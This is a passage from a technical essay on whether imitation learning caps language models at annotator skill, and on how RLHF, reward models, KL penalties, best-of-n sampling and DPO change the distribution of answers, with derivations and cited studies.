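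Abreu and colleagues tested interpolation directly. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 80,000 two-step facts, such as the birthplace of a certain book's author, each within a single simulated expert's knowledge. They then asked it for two-step facts that no single expert knew, where one expert knew the book's author and another knew the author's birthplace. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut that ignored the connection between the two steps. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

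When the model could write out the middle step first, accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into an easier kind, because an expert exists for each step. The model still beats the best expert on each question, which less noise and specialization can hardly achieve. Unlike annotators, however, the simulated experts in this experiment made no mistakes.

There is less evidence that different priors let a model outperform the people it imitates. Cunningham imagines a model trained on centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. Asked where Venus will be on a given date, the model gives the astronomers' mistaken answer. Given the start of an observation log for that date, it might predict the true position, because it has learned what people saw as well as what they believed. Cunningham knew of no clear case where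 this had happened.

Using people's tacit knowledge requires more than SFT. People can often tell that a text is persuasive without being able to write one like it. A developer can train a model to predict those judgments, then use it to search for a text, and may find one better than anything the judges could write. The model imitates people's judgments instead of their answers, and the search is an extra step. Cunningham gives RLHF as an example of this approach.

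### The case for a cap

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments from 2019 and 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a model trained to predict text "cannot improve on the training data" because it learns only to produce realistic continuations. Gwern also doubted that quality labels would help much. A model can learn an author's style if each training text begins with the author's name, but "5 stars" is a much subtler property.

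Taken literally, the claim that imitation is capped at the human average is too strong, as the chess models show. But those models could learn which choice was most popular, and many tasks have no such choice. In a common chess position, thousands of people have chosen between perhaps thirty legal moves, and one move is usually the most popular. If a hundred people write an essay on whether cities should ban cars, they write a hundred different essays, so there is no most popular essay for the model to converge on.

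Greedy decoding picks the most common option at each step. Suppose 30 out of 100 wedding toasts in the demonstrations open with a dictionary definition of love, and the other 70 open in 70 different ways. Greedy decoding will open with the definition, even if the other 70 openings are all better. Training on these toasts doesn't teach the model to prefer the better openings, because the demonstrations don't record which toasts made people laugh.

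An essay contains many small decisions that have a majority answer, such as how to spell "accommodate" and when the Second World War ended. A model trained by imitation and sampled at a low temperature should make fewer errors on these than the average annotator, and perhaps fewer than anyone. But it has no comparable way to find a better argument. This may partly explain why Stiennon and colleagues' supervised summarizers, even with greedy decoding, lost to human summaries slightly more often than they won.

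The view that imitation stops near the expert's level is also common outside this debate. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the wider field, presents imitation mainly as a way to get an expert's behavior from a faster, more compact system. Such a system may handle larger problems than the expert could, but its designers don't generally intend it to find better solutions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists an "abstraction barrier" among possible obstacles to superintelligence. AI systems learn mostly from concepts people have already formed, so they may be unable to form new ones from raw data, and individual systems could level off near human ability. The report leaves open how important this barrier is and suggests that interactive learning and reinforcement learning may be needed to get past it.

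Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitation has a different limit, because an imitator can copy what people know but not their ability to keep learning. One could test this by training a model on the full record of a chess program's progress from beginner to grandmaster, then having the model continue that progress with no further training. If Byrnes is right, the improvement should stop about where the record does. A critic objected in the comments that a system that keeps adding knowledge to a database is also learning. This dispute is about how long a model can keep improving, so it has little bearing on whether a single answer can be better than the annotators' answers.

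Gwern has also argued against such a cap. In a later online debate, someone proposed that the simplest way for a very large model to represent all human writing might be a single superhuman reasoner, plus a list of the ways in which various groups of people fall short of it. Gwern replied that a modest version of this almost has to be true. A large model has memorized more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any person. Its imitation of one person in response to one prompt may be limited, but a user with many prompts can draw out more knowledge than any individual has. Gwern argued that anyone who denies this must believe that no prompt or further training could ever draw out more than human-sized portions of the model's knowledge.

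The other participant didn't find that so strange. Some knowledge might come out only when a prompt sounds as though a certain kind of person wrote it, such as an American gun rights activist, so no single prompt would bring out everything.

Gwern's two positions are compatible because the first concerns the quality of the text a model produces by default and the second concerns the breadth of its knowledge. Breadth is enough to beat the best single person on a wide enough test. For example, no annotator could match an SFT model on a quiz that covered Catalan grammar, tax law and forty programming languages. But the model might not beat a good tax lawyer on tax law, and Gwern thought measurement was needed to determine how far the advantage extends.

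### What remains of the cap

Few measurements of this kind exist for real assistants. The Llama 2 team made one informal check. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, prioritizing quality over quantity, they manually compared the annotators' answers with the SFT model's on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the annotators', and they concluded that they could put more annotation effort into preference comparisons.

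This is decent evidence that the model wasn't much worse than its annotators, but it can't show that the model was better, because a perfect copy of them would also be competitive. The team reported an overall impression rather than a count of wins and losses, and even a careful count of 180 comparisons would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The check also doesn't identify the best annotators, so it provides little evidence about the stricter cap in the same paper.

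The claim that imitation is capped at the human average is wrong as a general rule. It holds for a perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1 and learns from people who all answer the same kinds of prompts. An imitator can do better than the average person it learns from, and sometimes better than all of them, if it samples at a lower temperature and people make different mistakes, or if it learns from specialists who mostly answer what they know. Karpathy's picture is also too pessimistic about assistants because their knowledge comes mostly from pretraining on text by many people who know more than the average labeler.

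The Llama 2 version of the claim, that imitation is capped at the level of the most skilled annotators, also fails if it means the best annotator overall. It holds up much better if it means the best annotator for each prompt. The clearest evidence against that reading is Abreu and colleagues' experiment with two-step facts, which used invented facts and experts that never made mistakes. In open-ended writing, the best of a hundred essays is unusual, and SFT moves the model towards what is usual. A developer can raise the level by choosing better demonstrations, even the work of great authors, but SFT still doesn't indicate which demonstration is best.

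## How RLHF reshapes the distribution of answers

How RLHF changes the mix of good and bad answers depends largely on the scores that the reward model learns from people's comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

For each Reddit post in their summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from the current model, the SFT model, the original poster and some simple baselines. Labelers then picked the better of two summaries.

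To turn such choices into a score for each answer, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. In this model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

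Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95% of the time. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

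*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a real comparison of two answers to a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person who asked preferred GPT-4's answer. If a reward model scores the two answers equally, this comparison adds 0.69 to the loss. It adds only 0.05 if the reward model scores GPT-4's answer 3 points higher, and 3.05 if it scores that answer 3 points lower.

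Comparisons alone can't establish that an answer is good in any absolute sense, because adding 10 points to both scores would leave the comparison unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set a reference point by shifting all the scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero.

### From scores to a changed model

Once the reward model has scored an answer, a policy-gradient method changes the language model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

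$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better the answer is than the model's usual answer to that prompt. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one less likely.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method that takes an answer's score and subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −3, their advantages are 2.7, 1.3, 0 and −4, so the update pushes hardest against the worst answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, estimates the usual score with a separate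 network and limits how much the model can change in each update.

The SFT update has the same form, with an advantage of 1 for every demonstration. It makes other answers, both good and bad, less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

RLHF can directly discourage only the answers that the model writes during training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts. If the model answered each prompt once in one pass, a type of failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about three times.

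### What the training aims for

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the starting model, usually the SFT model. With the KL penalty included, RLHF tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model has seen. The first reason would apply even to a perfect reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time.

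With the penalty, the optimum takes only a few lines to derive. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

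Training can't change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The new probability of an answer is then proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Take the prompt that asks for a sentence using a particular word, with some made-up probabilities and scores:

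| Answer | Score | Starting model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the word correctly | 1 | 40% | 49% | 76% | 91% |
| Recites the definition | 0 | 30% | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| Treats it as a synonym for wealth | −2 | 30% | 20% | 3% | 0.2% |

The recited definition becomes less probable at low $\beta$ only because the probability of the correct answer rises so much. DPO is based on the same formula. Zeng and colleagues show that solving it for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities.

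### Covering every answer or settling on a few

SFT and RLHF both minimize a KL divergence from some target, but in opposite directions. The forward KL in SFT averages over the demonstrators' answers, while the reverse KL in RLHF, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averages over the model's own.

Suppose that half the wedding toasts in the target are funny, half are sentimental, and none are gibberish. Two flawed models would get very different results:

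| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes only funny toasts | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Writes both kinds equally often, but gibberish half the time | 0.69 | Infinite |

Forward KL is called mass-covering because it heavily penalizes a model for leaving out anything in the target. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) credits this pressure to cover everything for models' ability to write sentences that weren't in their training data. The same pressure can also put some probability on bad answers. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it penalizes a model only slightly for ignoring part of the target, as long as what the model does write is in the target.

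*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this contrast matters only when a model can't match its target. A flexible enough model would reach the same target with either direction of the KL divergence. The more important difference is therefore in the targets, which are what demonstrators write for SFT and $\pi^*$ for RLHF.

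Often $\pi^*$ is itself narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, whose probability is then zero for practical purposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but the proof allows probabilities this small.

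Training can also narrow the answers further than the target requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers as right or wrong. A model that writes one token at a time can easily learn to repeat one right answer. To give all the right answers in the correct proportions, it has to get the probabilities right at every point where those answers diverge. With a small $\beta$, training therefore tends to move towards a few right answers, even if the target includes many. The paper's prediction is qualitative, so it doesn't establish how much variety a typical RLHF model loses.

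### The quality example after RLHF

In the earlier example of a perfect imitator, the quality of answers followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If that model goes through RLHF with a reward equal to quality $q$ and with $\beta = 1$, the new distribution is

$$\pi^*(q) \propto e^{-q^2/2}\,e^{q} \propto e^{-(q-1)^2/2}.$$

This is a normal distribution with the same spread, shifted up to a mean of 1, so the best answers have improved as much as the worst.

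Now suppose the reward model only recognizes bad answers. It takes 3 points off any answer below −1 and treats all the others alike. Bad answers become about 20 times less likely relative to the rest, while the other answers keep their proportions. A third reward model might follow quality up to +1 and give the same score to everything above that. The table compares these three with best-of-4 sampling, in which a perfect judge picks the best of four answers from the SFT model. The last column is the KL divergence from the SFT model:

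| Method | Mean quality | Below −1 | Above +2 | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0 |
| RLHF, reward equals quality | 1.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.50 |
| RLHF, 3 points off below −1 | 0.27 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.14 |
| RLHF, reward flat above +1 | 0.66 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0.25 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.06% | 8.8% | 0.64 |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. They assume an exact normal distribution, made-up rewards and training that reaches its optimum.

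The shape of the reward decides whether RLHF trims the lower tail or shifts the whole distribution. The Llama 2 team claimed both that RLHF removes the worst answers and that it can produce writing better than the best annotators'. Removing the worst answers only requires a reward model that can recognize bad ones, but surpassing the best annotators requires one that can tell good answers from excellent ones, which is probably harder.

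Best-of-4 and the reward equal to quality have almost the same mean, but best-of-4 produces about 1/36 as many bad answers and only about half as many excellent ones. The trimmed model has lost nearly all its bad answers but would beat the SFT model in only 57% of comparisons, while the model with the shifted distribution would win 76%.

### The shape of real rewards

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss should give large score differences where people agree and small ones where they don't. At $\beta = 1$, RLHF multiplies the relative probability of two answers by the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 95 people in 100 prefer a mediocre answer to a terrible one, the odds are 19 to 1, so the mediocre answer becomes 19 times as likely relative to the terrible one as it was before. If only 55 in 100 prefer an excellent answer to a good one, the factor is 1.2. So on tasks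 where people agree about what is bad but not about what is excellent, RLHF should mostly make bad answers less likely.

People may also agree on small improvements to answers that are already very good, in which case the reward keeps growing. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A user might barely notice the difference, but RLHF at $\beta = 1$ raises the second answer's probability relative to the first tenfold. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a reward model can reliably tell such answers apart.

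They replaced the reward $r$ with $\log\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{good}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{good}}$ is the score of an answer that is good enough. For helpfulness, they used a score that about 15% of the SFT model's answers would exceed. The new reward is nearly linear well below that score and nearly flat well above it, much like the third reward in the table. The factor of ten falls to 1.01.

In tests on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the changed reward gave higher win rates over the SFT model than the original reward did at every KL divergence tried. At similar divergences, it also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. These scores came from the reward model used in training, so some of the lost high-scoring answers may not have been excellent.

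*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar idea from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person. The researchers trained a small Gemma model with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In the harmlessness reward, they doubled the penalty for scores below a threshold and made the reward grow only logarithmically above it. Excluding ties, the resulting answers were less harmful than the ordinary RLHF model's in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%, according to a model judge. This suggests that developers can use RLHF to target the worst answers without making the model less helpful, though a win rate doesn't show how many of those answers disappeared.

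### The mathematics of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling gives a bad answer only if all $n$ draws are bad. If a share $F$ of the model's answers fall below some level of quality, the share after best-of-n is $F^n$, which is how 15.9% becomes 0.06% with four draws. For a single answer $y$ with a score that no other answer shares, the new probability is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

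Researchers long used a simple formula for how far this moves the output from the starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the right-hand side of the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many draws are taken. With 100 draws, the formula gives 3.6.

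The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. The formula therefore works well for a few draws of a long essay but poorly for a yes-or-no question. It is exact in the normal example, where quality is continuous. Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can win at most $n/(n+1)$ of its comparisons with the starting model, or 80% for four draws.

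The divergence can be much larger when it is averaged over the starting model's answers (forward KL) rather than the best-of-$n$ answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \log n$ for this direction, which is about 94 with 100 draws. Forward KL is very sensitive to answers that the starting model often gives but best-of-100 almost never keeps.

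In theory, $\pi^*$ gets the highest average reward possible for a given KL divergence from the starting model. In the normal-distribution example, ideal RLHF could match the mean reward of best-of-4 with a divergence of 0.53 instead of 0.64. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that actual reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Most of their runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, it affected quality much like stopping training early. The formula for $\pi^*$ therefore describes what RLHF aims for, but a real training run may produce a different distribution.

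### When the scores are noisy

So far, the example has assumed a reward model that scores quality perfectly. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple alternative in which the score is true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of any gain in score that is a real gain in quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

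When a judge's scores contain as much noise as real variation in quality, half of the apparent improvement comes from noise. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raises the average score by 1.46 but the average quality by only 0.73. With a perfect judge, quality would rise by 1.03.

Noise affects RLHF a little differently. With the same noisy reward and $\beta$ at 1, mean quality still rises to 1, but the score rises by 2 and the KL divergence doubles to 1, because the model also moves towards answers that the reward model happens to overrate. If the developer raises $\beta$ to keep the divergence at 0.5, mean quality rises only to 0.71, with 4.4% of answers below −1 instead of 2.3%, and 9.8% above +2 instead of 15.9%.

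How well trimming works depends mostly on how many bad answers the reward model misses. If it misses a tenth of the answers below −1, the 3-point penalty reduces bad answers to 2.7% instead of 0.9%. Even an enormous penalty would leave 1.9%, because it would not apply to the missed answers.

Independent noise makes RLHF less efficient, but by itself it would never make answers worse as their scores rise. Gao and colleagues found that quality fell after long enough training, so real reward models must also have other kinds of errors that training can exploit.

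### Answers the starting model would never give

Because the optimum multiplies old probabilities, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit comes from sampling. Suppose a brilliant answer has a chance of one in a trillion and ordinary answers score 0. Raising its chance to 1% would require a reward of about $23\beta$, and the language model would first have to write the answer during training.

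Rare answers are at a disadvantage even when the model finds them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two answers earn the same reward, RLHF leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the starting model writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another, the ideal RLHF model does too. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem for verifiable rewards, where training shifts probability toward the lines of reasoning the starting model already produced most often and away from rarer ones.

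A higher reward can overcome an answer's lower starting probability if $\beta$ is low enough. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.75, but the better one starts out 6.7 times less likely. It becomes the more likely answer only when $\beta$ is below about 0.13.

SFT doesn't have this limitation. A demonstration can contain an answer that the model would never have written, and the loss stays high until the model gives that answer a reasonable probability. This is a good reason to begin with SFT, which can make better answers likely enough for RLHF to sample and reinforce.

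Repeated rounds of RLHF can also make answers likely that the SFT model would rarely write. Stiennon and colleagues describe a loop in which the trained model writes new answers, people compare them, and the developer updates the reward model and trains again. If each round uses the previous round's model as its starting point, then in the normal example, with reward equal to quality and $\beta = 1$, each round raises the mean by 1. The SFT model has a one-in-32,000 chance of writing an answer above +4. That chance rises to one in 740 after one round, one in 44 after two, and about one in six after three.

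In theory, three such rounds give the same result as a single round with $\beta$ cut to a third, but the single round would rely on a reward model trained on hardly any answers above +4. With repeated rounds, people can compare the better answers as they become common, and those comparisons can train the reward model to tell them apart.

The example generously assumes that there is no upper limit to the quality of the SFT model's answers. If the model can't write anything better than +2.5, reweighting will only bring more of its answers close to +2.5. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A model rewarded for checking its arithmetic on easy problems may start checking it on hard ones too, and solve some that it had never solved in training.

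## Why judging answers can teach more than writing them

The Llama 2 team argues that RLHF can train a model to write better answers than its annotators. This depends on people being able to recognize better answers than they could write. If they can, a person's choice between two wedding toasts gives a developer information that the person's own toast would not.

Comparisons show which answers are better, although they don't contain more information than demonstrations. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, and a full ranking of nine, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked at once, supplies at most 18.5 bits. A demonstration can specify hundreds of words, but it doesn't show what a better or worse answer would look like, whereas a ranking of nine answers provides 36 comparisons of quality.

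The argument is only sound if people judge answers more reliably than they write them, and if models learn to judge well more easily than they learn to write well.

### How often judges agree

If people judge reliably, they should mostly agree, whereas guessing would produce 50% agreement. In the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a separate group who supplied none.

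The judges were probably right more often than they agreed, because two judges disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each judge independently finds it with probability $p$. Two judges then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 73% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three such judges would be right 93% of the time. A reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons can average out independent mistakes in a similar way, but not mistakes that most judges share, such as a preference for confident answers.

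InstructGPT's reward models were about as good as one more labeler at judging answers. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the held-out group. Most of what the models learned therefore also applied to labelers whose judgments were not in the training data.

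High agreement took some work. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues (2019), labelers often disagreed with the researchers and tended to prefer summaries that copied the original text. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions, so the 77% partly measures how well the labelers learned the researchers' standards. Screening seems to matter less, since InstructGPT's second group of labelers, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the first group, who had passed it.

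None of this shows that people are more consistent when they compare than when they write. Agreement between judges is measured as a percentage and variation between writers as a spread in quality, with no obvious way to convert one into the other. A fair test would be to give the same people equal time for each task, train a model on each set of data, and compare the resulting models. Without such a test, the Llama 2 team's "arguably" is about the right level of confidence.

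### A step that adds no information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points to a series of studies in which training a language model with a reward model worked better than DPO, which trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. This is puzzling because the reward model learns people's preferences only from those comparisons. When it scores new answers that nobody has judged, the scores can't contain new information about what people like, so DPO ought to do at least as well.

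Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, the language model writes new answers and a reward model scores them. RLHF is online, and standard DPO is offline.

To see why the two should give the same result, take the formula for the ideal RLHF model and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any language model therefore implies a score for every answer, based on how much more likely it makes the answer than the starting model did. DPO fits these implied scores to the comparisons with the same loss that a reward model uses:

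$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The term with $Z$ has disappeared because it is the same for both answers.

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and 80 people in 100 prefer A. A reward model will learn to score A higher by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF then makes A four times as likely as B, so the model gives A 80% of the time. DPO trains the language model so that its implied scores differ by $\ln 4$, and that model also gives A 80% of the time.

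Swamy and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning and DPO produce the same language model under three conditions. Training has to find the best possible fit, the reward model has to be able to represent exactly the same scores as the language model can imply, and the developer's model has to be able to become the ideal language model. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same set of scores, so they find the same scores. Reinforcement learning looks for the language model that is ideal for those scores, which DPO has already found. The result holds even if the comparisons are few or unrepresentative.

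A developer could train a model to prefer each demonstration to an answer the model has just written. In a related theorem, Swamy and colleagues show that a simple version of this method changes the model, on average, exactly as SFT does. Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't help unless something indicates which of those answers are good.

### The gap in practice

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on the Reddit summarization data with Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model offline, using DPO on about 93,000 comparisons. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model and adding only one layer.

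For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. DPO then trained the model to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. Both versions used the same algorithm, settings and number of training steps, so they differed only in their training data. The online version is simpler than standard RLHF because the model wrote all its summaries in one batch before training began.

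With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online training even improved models already trained with DPO, although no one supplied new comparisons.

One of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap and found reasons to doubt that any of them is the whole story:

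| Possible explanation | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- |
| A model's own answers are better training material | The reward model's judgments of those answers contain no new human preferences |
| Offline training lets the model drift too far from the starting model | Both versions had the same penalty for drifting |
| More examples make the best model easier to find | Nearly tripling the online training data barely changed the win rate |
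| Reward models make better use of varied comparisons | Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, which this leaves unexplained |

The case against the first explanation is the weakest, because it rests on an argument rather than an experiment. A student who does extra exercises learns no facts beyond those in the textbook, but may still understand it better. A model might likewise learn more from the same comparisons when it is trained on its own answers.

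### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues favor a sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap. In many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Their example is a maze, where checking that a path reaches the exit without going through a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction.

Writing has the same structure. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what the ideal RLHF model has to know at each token. In a slightly simplified form, its probability for the next token $y_t$ is

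$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the average runs over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer after $y_t$.

Suppose a summary earns a reward of 2 if it mentions the poster's deadline and 0 if it doesn't, with $\beta = 1$. A reward model only has to detect the deadline, while the model writing the summary has to choose each word according to where it is likely to lead. If the starting model would go on to mention the deadline 60% of the time after "by" but only 10% of the time after "with", the ideal model's odds of choosing "by" over "with" are 2.9 times the starting model's. The reward model can score summaries without these percentages, but a model trained with DPO has to account for them because it can represent a preference only through its token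 probabilities.

This matters if neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, which Swamy and colleagues consider likely. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will then learn a fairly simple standard, and reinforcement learning will search only among writers that are ideal by that standard. DPO searches among all possible writers, including many that fit the comparisons without following any simple standard. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, DPO would match RLHF if its search were restricted in the same way, but the only practical way they know to do this is to train a reward model first.

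This would solve the puzzle because RLHF would just be making better use of the information in the comparisons, so the reward model wouldn't have to create any. RLHF's advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, but 93,000 were evidently too few.

There is some evidence that judging summaries is simple. Swamy and colleagues found that in best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries chose among them about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

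The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. A developer can try to infer what the demonstrators were aiming for, express it as a reward and train the model to achieve it, instead of training the model to copy their words. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods beat ordinary SFT. Some of SFT's weakness may therefore come from how it uses demonstrations rather than from the demonstrations themselves.

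### Shrinking the gap

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

The first experiment made the writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o compared the summaries, since no human comparisons existed for this task. Because the summaries are so short, a model that can judge them can find the best one with little extra work. A round of online training after DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point.

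They then made the judging harder by replacing people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement here. A second pass of DPO raised the score slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

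Both results fit the prediction, which is impressive because Swamy and colleagues derived it from the explanation before testing it. But each test also changed other things. Two-word summaries leave less room for one model to outperform another. The ROUGE-L test may show only that online training fails when the reward model is poor, since a reward model can't predict the exact wording of a reference summary it has no access to. The 1-point gain also isn't directly comparable with the earlier 10 to 12 points, because that gap was between DPO and online training that started from the SFT model.

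### Wording as a rival explanation

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that the scores a language model implies are often less accurate than those of a separate reward model, but they deny that this is because the language model has to learn to both write and judge.

Their test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. They used DPO-style training to teach a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. The model's implied scores ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of new comparisons, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the Pythia model never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

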